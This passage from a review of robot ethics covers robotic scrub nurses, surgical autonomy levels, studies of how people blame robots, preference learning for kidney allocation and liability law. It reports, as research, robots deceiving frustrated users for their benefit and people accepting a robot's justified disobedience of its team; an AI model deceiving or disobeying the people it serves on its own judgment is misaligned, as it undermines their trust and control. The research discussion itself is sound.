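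Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues (2024) at the Technical University of Munich wanted a robot that would act before the surgeon asked. For *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments*, they used recordings of 62 gallbladder removals at their own hospital. All were keyhole operations, in which the surgeon works through narrow tubes and follows a camera inside the abdomen. Surgeons and other medical specialists labelled the instruments in the videos and, in 50 of them, the phases of the operation. The team's program learned to predict the next instrument from about six seconds before the surgeon withdrew the current one. It adjusts uncertain predictions using a table of the instruments surgeons normally use in each phase.

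The team tested the program on eight of the recorded operations and reported that it could anticipate 71.54% of the instruments. This figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of needed instruments that the program predicted. The second share was 70.31%, so the robot would miss roughly seven of the about 24 instrument changes in an average operation.

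| Instrument | When the surgeon needs it | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Grasper (left side) | Mostly when one phase gives way to the next | 95.7% |
| Coagulation suction tube | While preparing tissue | 77.8% |
| Retrieval bag | Once, to pack the gallbladder | 54.1% |
| Scissors | After clipping, which varies with the surgeon and the anatomy | 34.5% |
| Irrigator (right side) | During bleeding or heavy smoke | 16.6% |

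The program does best when the operation goes as usual. Surgeons needed the irrigator on the right side only three times in the test operations, so the program's score for that instrument is very uncertain, but emergencies will always be rare in such recordings. The table of normal uses may even make things worse in an emergency, since it makes the robot less likely to choose instruments that are unusual for the phase.

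The robot also learned local customs from the recordings. Surgeons at the Munich hospital routinely leave a drain in the patient after this operation, but many elsewhere do not. The program predicts this step fairly well, but nothing in its training could show that the step is optional.

Wagner and colleagues surveyed 50 German surgeons about what disrupts their work, and the surgeons pointed to staff shortages, inexperience and a lack of standard procedures. The team reports no such survey of scrub nurses, whose job the robot is meant to do. The recordings don't show the nurses either, because the camera is inside the patient. The program could learn from them which instrument a surgeon used next, but not what the nurse had noticed in the room, such as a dropped swab or a worried anaesthetist.

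More recent systems use models that let a robot act on ordinary speech. *RoboNurse-VLA* (2024) describes a robot that combines voice commands with vision and can grasp instruments it has not seen before. Its developers left obstacle avoidance and clinical trials to future work. *Give me scissors* (Luo, 2026) presents a two-armed robot designed to deliver instruments without collisions.

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually explicit rules for when a robot should hold back. The team used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulated operations.

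- The robot slows down as it nears a protected area around the surgeon, and stops at the edge.
- It breaks off a handover and moves away if someone comes unexpectedly close.
- It makes an emergency stop if it senses abnormal force, excessive speed or persistent shaking in its joints, and stays still until a person restarts it.
- It may fetch gauze early because it expects the surgeon to need some, but it hands the gauze over only when it has seen or heard that the disinfection is finished.

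The last rule resembles what a good nurse does, since it separates guessing what comes next from knowing that the team is ready. The other three protect people from the robot's body. None of the four covers a danger that the robot notices but did not cause. RoboAssist tracks supplies so that it can fetch whatever is missing, not to check whether a sponge is still in the patient.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

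Researchers use a scale borrowed from self-driving cars to describe how much a surgical robot does by itself. The names and definitions below combine those in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves its instruments as the surgeon directs |
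| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Performs a whole task while the surgeon watches and can step in |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with very little human help |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement |

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears surgical robots for sale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a scale of autonomy levels to rate every robot cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at level 1 and 6% are at level 3. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, is at level 1 because a surgeon at a console controls every movement.

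Sources apply the scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Bone milling looks more like level 2 or 3 under the table's definitions, since it is one supervised step in a longer operation.

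A robot can rank high on the scale and still make few ethical choices. The milling robot, for example, removes the bone that the surgeon has told it to remove. A robotic scrub nurse may never touch the patient, but if it counted sponges, it would need a rule for when to interrupt the surgeon. The scale describes how the robot shares the work with the surgeon and does not cover the assistant.

Research systems have gone further towards autonomy than most products. In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam (2021) claim level 3 autonomy for STAR. An operator chose among plans the robot had generated, and STAR then sewed together the intestines of living pigs. By contrast, people remotely controlled the humanoid robots that surgeons and engineers in San Diego used in 2026 to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons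 Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. In one operation, a second robot briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside, but a human assistant gave most of the other help at the bedside, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026).

### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

The best-known recent experiment in autonomous surgery also comes largely from Johns Hopkins, though its team shares no author with the harm-catalogue papers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. They tested it on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, and it succeeded on all eight.

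SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the first uses recent camera images to generate an instruction in words, either the next of 17 steps or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the robot learned to recover from mistakes. The training data contained about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then corrected the error. In one test, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the first model redirected it to one.

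Kim and colleagues write that SRT-H worked without human intervention, but this describes only the surgeon's part of the job. The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, which is normally a surgical nurse's role, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The summary also reports that the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. The first model chose the right correction 70% of the time.

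Axel Krieger, one of the team, told reporters that the work moves from robots that can execute tasks to robots that "truly understand surgical procedures" (OR Manager, *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback*, 2025). The results show that the robot can carry out this part of the operation and recover from small errors. But understanding a procedure also includes knowing when to abandon it, which the experiment hardly tested. The robot's corrections are 18 kinds of movement, so when it goes wrong, it tries again in a slightly different way. It operated on dead tissue, with no risk of bleeding or cardiac arrest, so the operator had few reasons to stop.

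Recordings of operations are a poor guide to why surgeons stop. If a surgeon pauses because she cannot tell which tube is which, the recording shows her instruments held still, just as it would if she were waiting for a nurse to load a clip. A program could learn the difference only if someone labelled the reason for each pause, and the nurse beside her might be able to help with that.

It also matters who made the recordings. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the operators as surgeons, but Krywko (2025), in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, reports that a trained research assistant made them. A research assistant can learn to place a clip very well without ever having to decide whether an operation should continue.

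### An appendix removed from a live rabbit

In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, who led the work on SRT-H, suggested fitting motion sensors to surgeons' ordinary hand tools, because the maker of the da Vinci would not release data on how its robots' arms move. Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul did much the same in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). They recorded a surgeon's movements on four live rabbits and trained a two-armed robot on 849 of the recordings. The robot then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits, cutting with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the robot began, and people finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

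The robot's estimate of the operation's phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon set the phase with a key and could take back control at any moment. Following these phases, a large part of a scrub nurse's work, was harder for this robot than the cutting.

When Yee and colleagues let the robot see how far its own jaws were open, it learned a bad reason to keep closing them, which was that they were already closed, so they removed that information. They also dropped 19 recordings because a phase was missing or the data ended early. Nothing suggests that a surgeon had broken off any of those attempts for a good reason, but a filter like this would remove such attempts, and a robot might learn to stop from them.

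For safety, the team relied on conditions that people had written. The robot could switch on the current only if its request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. These rules about the instrument are sensible, and a theatre nurse might have added some about the room, such as a requirement that nobody's hand is near the tip.

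The authors' affiliations include surgery, medicine and mechanical engineering, but not nursing or ethics.

### What theatre staff have been asked

Research on theatre nurses' views mostly concerns robots that surgeons control, or AI in general. Ye and Huang (2025), in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, pooled six studies in which theatre nurses agreed or disagreed with statements about AI. McBride, Steffens and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge and attitudes of theatre staff*, surveyed nurses, doctors and support staff at an Australian public hospital shortly before it began robot-assisted surgery. Neither study was designed to examine how a robot should behave when it does a nurse's job.

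*Challenges and opportunities in the implementation of a new robotic system* deals more directly with ethics. The researchers interviewed eight people, including surgeons, anaesthetists, theatre nurses and managers, about a new surgical robot. They counted 77 remarks about ethical conflicts, of which 33 concerned economic interests, 26 patient safety and 18 whether the robot was ethically acceptable. The sample is too small and mixed to show what nurses in particular think. But the remarks suggest that theatre staff, like the patients and relatives in the PfleKoRo interviews, have concerns about money and management that changing the robot would not remove.

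In *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, surgical nurses in particular stressed that they have to think further ahead than in other operations. Someone has to take one instrument off the robot's arm before putting on the next, and the surgeon, who sits at a console, may lose track of what is happening around the patient. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* cites two studies that call for nurses to be involved in decisions about new technology such as surgical robots, though this would give them a say in what a hospital introduces and not yet in what a robot does.

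The 2023 call therefore remains largely unanswered in the operating theatre, where there is little evidence that nurses or surgical assistants have helped write a robot's ethical rules. The Munich team left nurses' views of working with the robot to future research, and the published design of RoboAssist does not credit a nurse with any of its safety rules.

### Pausing, warning and handing over

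Theatre nurses could tell designers when in an operation a pause would do little harm and when it could kill the patient. A robotic scrub nurse that freezes while a patient is bleeding may do more harm than one that hands over the wrong clamp, whereas stopping is usually the safe choice for a robot that carries meals. If the count is one sponge short, for example, the robot might refuse to hand over the closing suture until someone has looked for the missing sponge, unless the surgeon says the patient is too unstable to wait.

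A junior nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior surgeon, but a robot has no career to lose, so its warnings could be useful to a team in which people are reluctant to speak. But if the Munich robot warned the surgeon whenever it had failed to predict an instrument, it could interrupt about seven times in a half-hour operation, nearly always wrongly, and the surgeon would soon ignore it. A fixed rule to warn only about a missing item or a breach of sterility would interrupt the surgeon less and be more useful, though engineers would first have to build a robot that can detect these things. Experienced nurses know which other warnings surgeons act on.

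Wagner and colleagues suggest that a human scrub nurse should supervise the robot while hospitals introduce it. This is safer, but at first it does little for the staff shortage that motivated the project. The nurse would also have to take over in the middle of an operation if the robot reached its limits. She would need to know which items are on the table and which are inside the patient, and she might not trust a count she had not done herself.

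Under a restart rule like RoboAssist's, a person must restart the robot after an emergency stop, but the surgeon and the scrub nurse cannot touch an unsterile switch. Unless the designers provide a sterile one, the job falls to the circulating nurse, who may have left the room to fetch blood.

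## Psychology and neuroscience: how people judge what a robot should do

Psychologists measure how people judge what a robot should do, whereas ethicists make those judgments themselves and nurses explain what a job involves. A designer might use the measurements to predict whether people will tolerate a robot, or to work out what the robot ought to do.

### The US Navy's project on moral competence

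In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research funded researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), Georgetown and Yale to study how robots could have moral competence. The Week's *The military wants to teach robots morality* reports funding of $7.5 million over five years. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the team. In RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), he describes moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree.

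Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, divided this ability into four parts in an interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown's news service:

- knowing the norms of the community one lives in
- guiding one's own behaviour by them
- noticing and evaluating other people's violations of them
- having the vocabulary to discuss violations, for instance to justify one or apologise for it

Most of the robots in the earlier cases have only the second part, and only for a few norms. Dori, the Korean home robot, has a little of the fourth, since it explains why it is watching someone before it agrees to stop.

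The psychologists in Malle's laboratory worked first. They searched thesauruses, lists of basic English and everyday conversation for the words people use about right and wrong, and began to turn their theory of blame into a form a programmer could use. The logicians were to build a series of reasoning systems, which Tufts University describes on the project's website. The first and fastest only flags a situation as ethically charged. The next combines deduction with analogy, and later ones reason more slowly and produce arguments that justify the robot's choice to a person. The roboticists were to fit all this into DIARC, their existing software for controlling robots. The psychologists would then test the prototype on people, asking whether they trusted its judgements and would leave a relative in its care.

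Scheutz thought engineers needed this help because their usual repairs do not work. *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* goes through those repairs in order.

1. A robot has a rule to do a certain action in a certain situation, and the action turns out to be wrong. The engineer adds a list of forbidden actions.
2. The robot now does nothing, which may also be wrong, so the engineer adds doing nothing to the list.
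3. In some situations every option is on the list. The engineer tells the robot to pick the option with the highest utility, but the robot's utility may have nothing to do with how badly people get hurt.
4. The engineer adds moral costs to the utility. The robot then weighs them against its other costs, and may wait for help instead of carrying a badly injured person to hospital because carrying uses too much energy.

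Scheutz's main example is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot knows that the drug would do no harm, but it must consult a remote supervisor first, and the connection is down. Scheutz thinks that a human carer's decision would depend partly on empathy and partly on whether the carer could later justify breaking the rule. He concludes that robots need to reason explicitly about duties and norms, as people do.

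The example is less of a dilemma than it seems, because doctors often prescribe a painkiller in advance, to be given as needed up to a set dose, so that a nurse does not have to phone anyone at night. A nurse on the team could have suggested the same arrangement for the robot. The project's website describes work for psychologists, logicians and roboticists but none for practitioners.

### Blame for a repairman and a repair robot

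The project's best-known finding is that people blame a robot and a human differently for the same choice. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz worked with Jodi Forlizzi, a design researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and John Voiklis of Brown to test whether this difference depends on the robot's appearance.

Participants read about a repairman, a repair robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system checking the rails in a coal mine. A train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching it to a side track would save the four but kill a miner working there. Half the participants read that the agent switched the train, and half that it did not. They then marked how much blame the agent deserved on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". The text for the robot was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing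 of a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one.

For the first experiment, the team recruited 633 participants online and paid them 50 cents each. The third experiment had 423 participants, and in that version the agent had to drop a heavy cart onto the track. The table gives average blame for the human and for the robot that either looked mechanical or, in one condition, was not pictured.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
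|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human much more for killing one miner than for letting four die. They blamed the mechanical-looking robot about equally for both, or slightly more for doing nothing. They judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical body makes people think of a rational machine without guilt, so they find it more acceptable for the machine to sacrifice one person for several.

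The evidence for this is weak. In the second experiment, the largest of the three with 941 participants, people blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate. In the first experiment, the difference disappeared when the story said that the agent might "direct the train toward the single miner". A direct comparison of the two robots in that experiment gave a p-value of .11, so a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if appearance had no effect. The published p-value for the third experiment without pictures is .031, but the test statistic gives about .06 on the usual two-sided test.

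The results for the AI system also don't fit the explanation well. It was meant to be the least human of the four agents, yet people blamed it in the same pattern as they blamed humans. Many participants, from 23% in the third experiment to 35.5% in the first, refused to blame a machine at all.

Later writers often leave out these doubts. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites the 2016 work as finding that the more human-like a robot is, the more people judge it as they would a human, and does not mention the failed experiment in its summary. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people on a different dilemma, in which the agent has to rescue somebody. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident. A survey of about 19,000 people found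 the same pattern. These studies did not repeat the mine experiment, so they neither confirm nor refute the difference in blame, but they do count against the idea that people simply want robots to save the greater number.

### Lying about pills and losing at Connect Four

Robots rarely face life-and-death dilemmas in their daily work. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) studied a more ordinary dilemma, whether a robot should deceive a frustrated person for that person's own good. The team, from Georgia Tech and Penn State, wanted to build a robot that could switch between ethical theories.

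One scenario was an older adult learning to sort pills, where deception might keep the person from giving up. The other was a child playing the board game Connect Four, whose opponent might lose on purpose or let the child cheat. The team surveyed 100 lay people online in January 2020 and 22 ethics experts the next month. Lay people gave their own view, while the experts gave the answer that each of five ethical theories implied, or answered "uncertain".

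Chen and colleagues then tested whether people treated the two scenarios differently. A p-value below .05 is the usual threshold for a real difference.

| Standard of judgement | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, five games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people's own view | .055 | below .001 |
| Utilitarianism | .219 | .002 |
| Kantian ethics | .063 | .032 |
| Social justice theory | .25 | .125 |
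| Ethics of care | .031 | .001 |
| Virtue ethics | .125 | .008 |

When the older adult and the child were both doing badly, lay people found deception about pills less acceptable than deception about the game, and four of the five theories gave the same result. This makes sense because someone who wrongly believes she can sort her pills may poison herself.

The first column supports much less. Only ethics of care passes the threshold, but for a sample this small the test depends entirely on the experts who answered the two scenarios differently. The test gives a value of .031 when six experts did so, all in the same direction, and .063 when five did. So the results for ethics of care and Kantian ethics differ by only one expert's answer.

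The survey cannot show how much ethicists disagree with the public, because the experts reported what theories imply, not what they thought was right. It also changed both the risk and the person's age at once, so a robot's designer could not tell from it whether people object to lying about medicine or to treating an old woman like a child.

A more basic difficulty is that a robot able to switch between theories needs a rule for when to switch. Switching is unnecessary when the theories agree, as most did about the pills, but when they disagree, somebody has to decide which one the robot should follow. Knowing what each theory implies is not enough to make that decision.

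### What neuroscience has supplied

Neuroscience has contributed much less than psychology to these projects. Scheutz and a colleague measured people's moral decision-making with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain by shining light through the scalp. Scheutz also mentions a brain-imaging study of whether people perceive a robot as something that can be wronged. Such measurements may detect reactions that people would not admit to in a questionnaire, but they measure the person, and an engineer cannot derive a rule for the robot from them.

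Malle told Stacey that it is a mistake to think of human morality as one "moral area" of the brain, and that it would be as much of a mistake to build a robot with a single moral module. He thinks perception, memory for norms, decision-making and communication all have to take part. This is useful advice about software, and it fits the difficulty that Google's models had in recognising on video a danger they could identify in text. An engineer could also reach the same conclusion without any knowledge of the brain.

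Rieder and colleagues used neuroscience differently, to compare machines with people and animals. None of this work gives neuroscientists a task that a robot's behaviour depends on. They are more likely to contribute clinical knowledge, such as the warning about sedatives in the invented case of water before surgery.

### Turning choices between kidney patients into weights

Work by a group centred on Duke University comes closest to joining the fields on the 2023 list, though it concerns an allocation algorithm rather than a robot. The group, which includes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, studies how people would choose between patients who need the same kidney. It relies on a method that economists also use to study consumers' choices. A robot has to interpret a room and act within seconds, whereas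 this kind of algorithm works from patients' records and leaves time for a person to check the result. Even so, a robot designer could use the same method to find out which patient people think a robot should help first.

Participants see two invented patients and choose one. After many such choices, a program estimates how much weight the participant gives to each feature, such as the number of dependent children. It assumes that

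ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ *w* × (*a* − *b*)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the participant picks patient A or patient B, *a* and *b* are the two patients' values on a feature, *w* is the weight of that feature, and the sum runs over all the features. Suppose one participant's weights are 0.4 for each child and 0.1 for each year of life that the transplant would add. Patient A has three children and would gain 10 years, while patient B has no children and would gain 15. The sum is 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.7, which means odds of about two to one, so the participant should pick A about two times in three. The program works backwards from the choices to the weights that fit them best.

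Rachel Freedman and colleagues used pooled choices in this way to produce one set of scores for patients in a simulated kidney exchange. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that the people surveyed differed too much for any single set of scores to represent them. If half of a group cares only about children and the other half only about years of life, the pooled scores reflect a compromise that nobody holds.

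The formula may not describe individuals well either. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about their choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight cannot express. For example, someone might ignore a patient's drinking up to a certain amount and count it heavily above that. The Andersons' program had the same problem with refusals of treatment, where no set of weights could reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. Six of the 20 people interviewed were unsure of their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

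### How stable people's choices are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their minds. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed on eight features, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a different order and layout each time.

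On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. People who took more features into account changed their answers more often.

People whose choices are less stable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent reasons both shifted most than for the steadiest participants. The error rate for the least steady group also generally rose as more time passed after training.

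Some of the changes may be improvements rather than noise that an engineer should average out. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that they need to ask people for their reasons. That would make the research more like the Andersons' conversations with an ethicist.

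Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show mathematically that choices between two options cannot reveal some values, even when people choose consistently. A person may care about the overall pattern of decisions as well as each one. Suppose a nurse wants a delivery robot to make sure that no patient is always served last. She cannot express this by choosing whether the robot should go first to room 3 or room 5, because the right choice depends on where it went the rest of the week. A program that learns only from such choices may miss her concern completely.

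They also argue that people sometimes cannot choose, as when a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If the survey forces an answer, the program records a conflict as a preference. In simulations, the program often learned people's values from considerably fewer questions when they could say they were undecided. A robot could also use these undecided answers to identify cases where it may need to call a nurse.

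### From how people judge to how a robot should act

People's judgements, however carefully measured, do not by themselves show what is right. If the appearance effect in the mine experiments is real, people blame a robot differently for the same deaths depending on how it is drawn. Nobody would conclude that a robot should let four miners die if it has a face and save them if it doesn't. The finding could reasonably influence what body designers give a robot, but not what rule it follows. It also gives some support to Hooker and Kim's complaint that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions.

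It is also unclear which judgement a designer should copy. In the first experiment, participants blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, yet they rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy when he switched it. A designer following these judgements would have to choose between minimising blame and maximising trust.

Some researchers nevertheless use public preferences as a standard for robots. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its benchmark from the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It asks whom a robot should help first instead of whom to spare, and compares the robot's choices with the strength of preferences in 117 countries, including the preference for the young over the old. This is a reasonable way to detect a robot that applies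 one culture's priorities everywhere, but it is much weaker as a standard of good conduct. In a country with a strong preference for the young, a hospital robot could match the benchmark by helping a young man with a sprained wrist before an old man who cannot breathe.

Psychologists reply that a robot has to work among people, whatever the right rule is. Malle and Scheutz argue that public perceptions will determine which robots people accept, and a robot can't protect patients who refuse to have it in the room. Scheutz reports experiments in which people accepted a robot's disobedience when it served the team's goal and the robot justified it. A designer who has good grounds for a rule can use such results to decide how the robot should explain its actions.

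People's predictions about a robot also affect safety. If relatives expect a home robot to catch a falling man and it is programmed only to call for help, they may leave him alone when they should not. The designer needs to know what people believe the robot will do, even if they are mistaken about what it should do. Hutler and colleagues' pragmatic argument for the Partnership Principle is that partners should be able to foresee each other's actions. Psychologists can clearly help with this by studying what people expect robots to do.

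A popular rule isn't necessarily a good one, since people may accept a robot that neglects a patient they never see. But public judgement can still have authority where the public has a right to decide. If a community may set its own priorities for allocating scarce kidneys, its members' views count as something like votes. The existing surveys are a poor substitute for a vote, though, because the participants were mostly paid volunteers answering hypothetical questions, with no chance to hear from a patient or a doctor first.

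Doctors may not want to decide alone who receives a kidney. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists preferred to judge patients' health and leave the social considerations to policymakers. They also cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the public favoured significantly different allocation policies. Of the 20 people they interviewed themselves, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a good deal of human oversight.

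## Law and economics: who pays when a robot causes harm

The 2023 list includes both law and economics, but Hutler and colleagues gave a task only to the lawyers. Beyond the advice lawyers give, law affects robot design more directly by determining who pays for an injury, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to change its design. Economists try to work out how strong that incentive is and which precautions it applies to.

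### How the law gets into a design

Suppose a robot arm is helping a nurse turn an old woman in bed. Her muscles resist, the arm keeps pushing, and her hip breaks. A lawyer would ask who had a duty of care towards her, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for her safety. The manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse could all have had one.

The lawyer would also ask whether they could have foreseen the injury. According to RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary*, which describes an EU-funded project on robots and the law, manufacturers, owners and users may be liable under fault-based rules if they could have foreseen the robot's behaviour and avoided it. Consulting practitioners can therefore affect a manufacturer's liability. A nurse in the PfleKoRo focus groups feared this kind of injury, and a manufacturer that had heard her warning could hardly claim that the accident was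 unforeseeable. A manufacturer that avoided asking nurses could still be liable, because the test covers what it could have foreseen as well as what it did foresee.

Courts generally judge nurses and surgeons by what a competent member of their profession would have done, but how far they may rely on a robot is less clear. Under Swiss law's principle of trust, a surgeon may rely on colleagues to do their part of the work properly. *Trusting robots* argues that the principle probably does not extend to robots. A robot cannot be criminally responsible, so if a surgeon could rely on it as she does on colleagues, there might be nobody to hold responsible for its mistakes. A surgeon could therefore meet the Partnership Principle, by reasonably believing that the robot would respect her obligations, and still be liable when it did not.

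The woman might instead claim that the arm was a defective product. She would then have to show that it was not safe enough, but not that anyone at the company had been careless.

These claims are based on two general rules. Under negligence, a person or company pays for harm only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

### A 400-euro sensor

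Suppose the manufacturer could fit the arm with a sensor that detects resistance. The sensor costs 400 euros per year of use and cuts the yearly chance of a 50,000-euro injury from 2% to 1%. The expected loss is the chance of injury multiplied by its cost, so it falls from 1,000 euros a year to 500. The sensor is worth fitting because it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

Many economists think courts should define carelessness by the same comparison, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The table shows what each party can then expect to pay per robot per year, in euros.

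| | Without sensor | With sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, under negligence | 1,000 | 400 |
| Patient, under negligence | 0 | 500 |
| Manufacturer, under strict liability | 1,000 | 900 |
| Patient, under strict liability | 0 | 0 |

The manufacturer fits the sensor under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining loss of 500 euros. Under negligence the patient bears it, because a manufacturer that fitted the sensor took enough care. The 500 euros is an average, and the loss falls unevenly. In a typical year, 99 of every 100 robots with the sensor injure nobody, and the other one leaves somebody with a loss of 50,000 euros.

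The rules can also lead to different designs when a court doesn't know which precautions were possible. Suppose software work costing 300 euros per robot per year could reduce the chance of injury further, from 1% to 0.2%. The work would reduce the expected cost of injuries by 400 euros, so under strict liability the manufacturer would do it. Under negligence, the patient's lawyer would have to discover that such software was possible. If the manufacturer thinks this is unlikely, it can save 300 euros by skipping the work.

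One drawback of strict liability is that the hospital has less reason to train its nurses or maintain the robot arm if the manufacturer pays for every injury.

### RoboLaw: engineers, philosophers and lawyers

RoboLaw ran from 2012 to 2014 and cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), an *Economist* article reposted by Robohub. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated the project. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and scholars of science and technology. They wrote guidelines for lawmakers on automated cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots.

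The lawyer Andrea Bertolini, also in Pisa, describes the method in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). Each chapter began with engineers explaining how the technology works and where it falls short, followed by an ethical analysis and then a legal analysis of the existing rules, the incentives they created, and possible alternatives. Starting with a specific technology has an advantage over asking a lawyer about robots in general, because a surgical robot and a companion robot for an old man raise different problems. The engineers' expertise also limited what the project covered. It left out drones partly because its engineers were not the right people to analyse them.

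RoboLaw also consulted people outside the team through questionnaires and three meetings. The Munich meeting included representatives of insurers, car companies, trade unions, practitioners of robotic surgery and associations of "cyborgs". RoboLaw also wanted to hear from carers' associations, but it counted only practitioners of robotic surgery as professional users, which left no obvious place for a nurse who would work beside a care robot.

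Bertolini and Palmerini presented the findings to the European Parliament in a chapter of *Upcoming issues of EU law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). In interviews for the project, doctors and others who worked with surgical robots said that surgeons had no adequate training or certification for using them. Any doctor with access to such a robot could operate with it, regardless of experience. Bertolini and Palmerini proposed a European certificate, which surgeons would earn through lessons, simulator training, supervised practice and a final exam, and would have to renew.

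For harm during robotic surgery, they wanted to keep the negligence standard for surgeons, so that a judge could consider everything that affected the surgeon's performance. But they feared that patients would then sue the manufacturer instead, because strict liability is easier to establish than a doctor's negligence. They therefore proposed limiting patients' right to sue the manufacturer. A patient could still sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for the machine's failure, and the hospital could then recover the money from the manufacturer.

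They also noted that the da Vinci records every command it receives, but neither the hospital nor the patient can normally access the recording. They wanted the law to give it to any patient who asks. This proposal shows how an engineer's knowledge can contribute to a legal rule, since a lawyer who did not know about the recording could not have proposed sharing it.

Care robots were a harder case because they do many things in many places. Their makers could not foresee every effect, and an old person might be unable to prove that a robot had malfunctioned. Bertolini and Palmerini suggested fitting each robot with a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to log what it sensed and what choices it made. They also suggested that the law might treat some care robots as legal persons, much as it treats companies, so that a robot would have its own money to pay for damage it caused. They did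 not mean that such a robot has a mind. They conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

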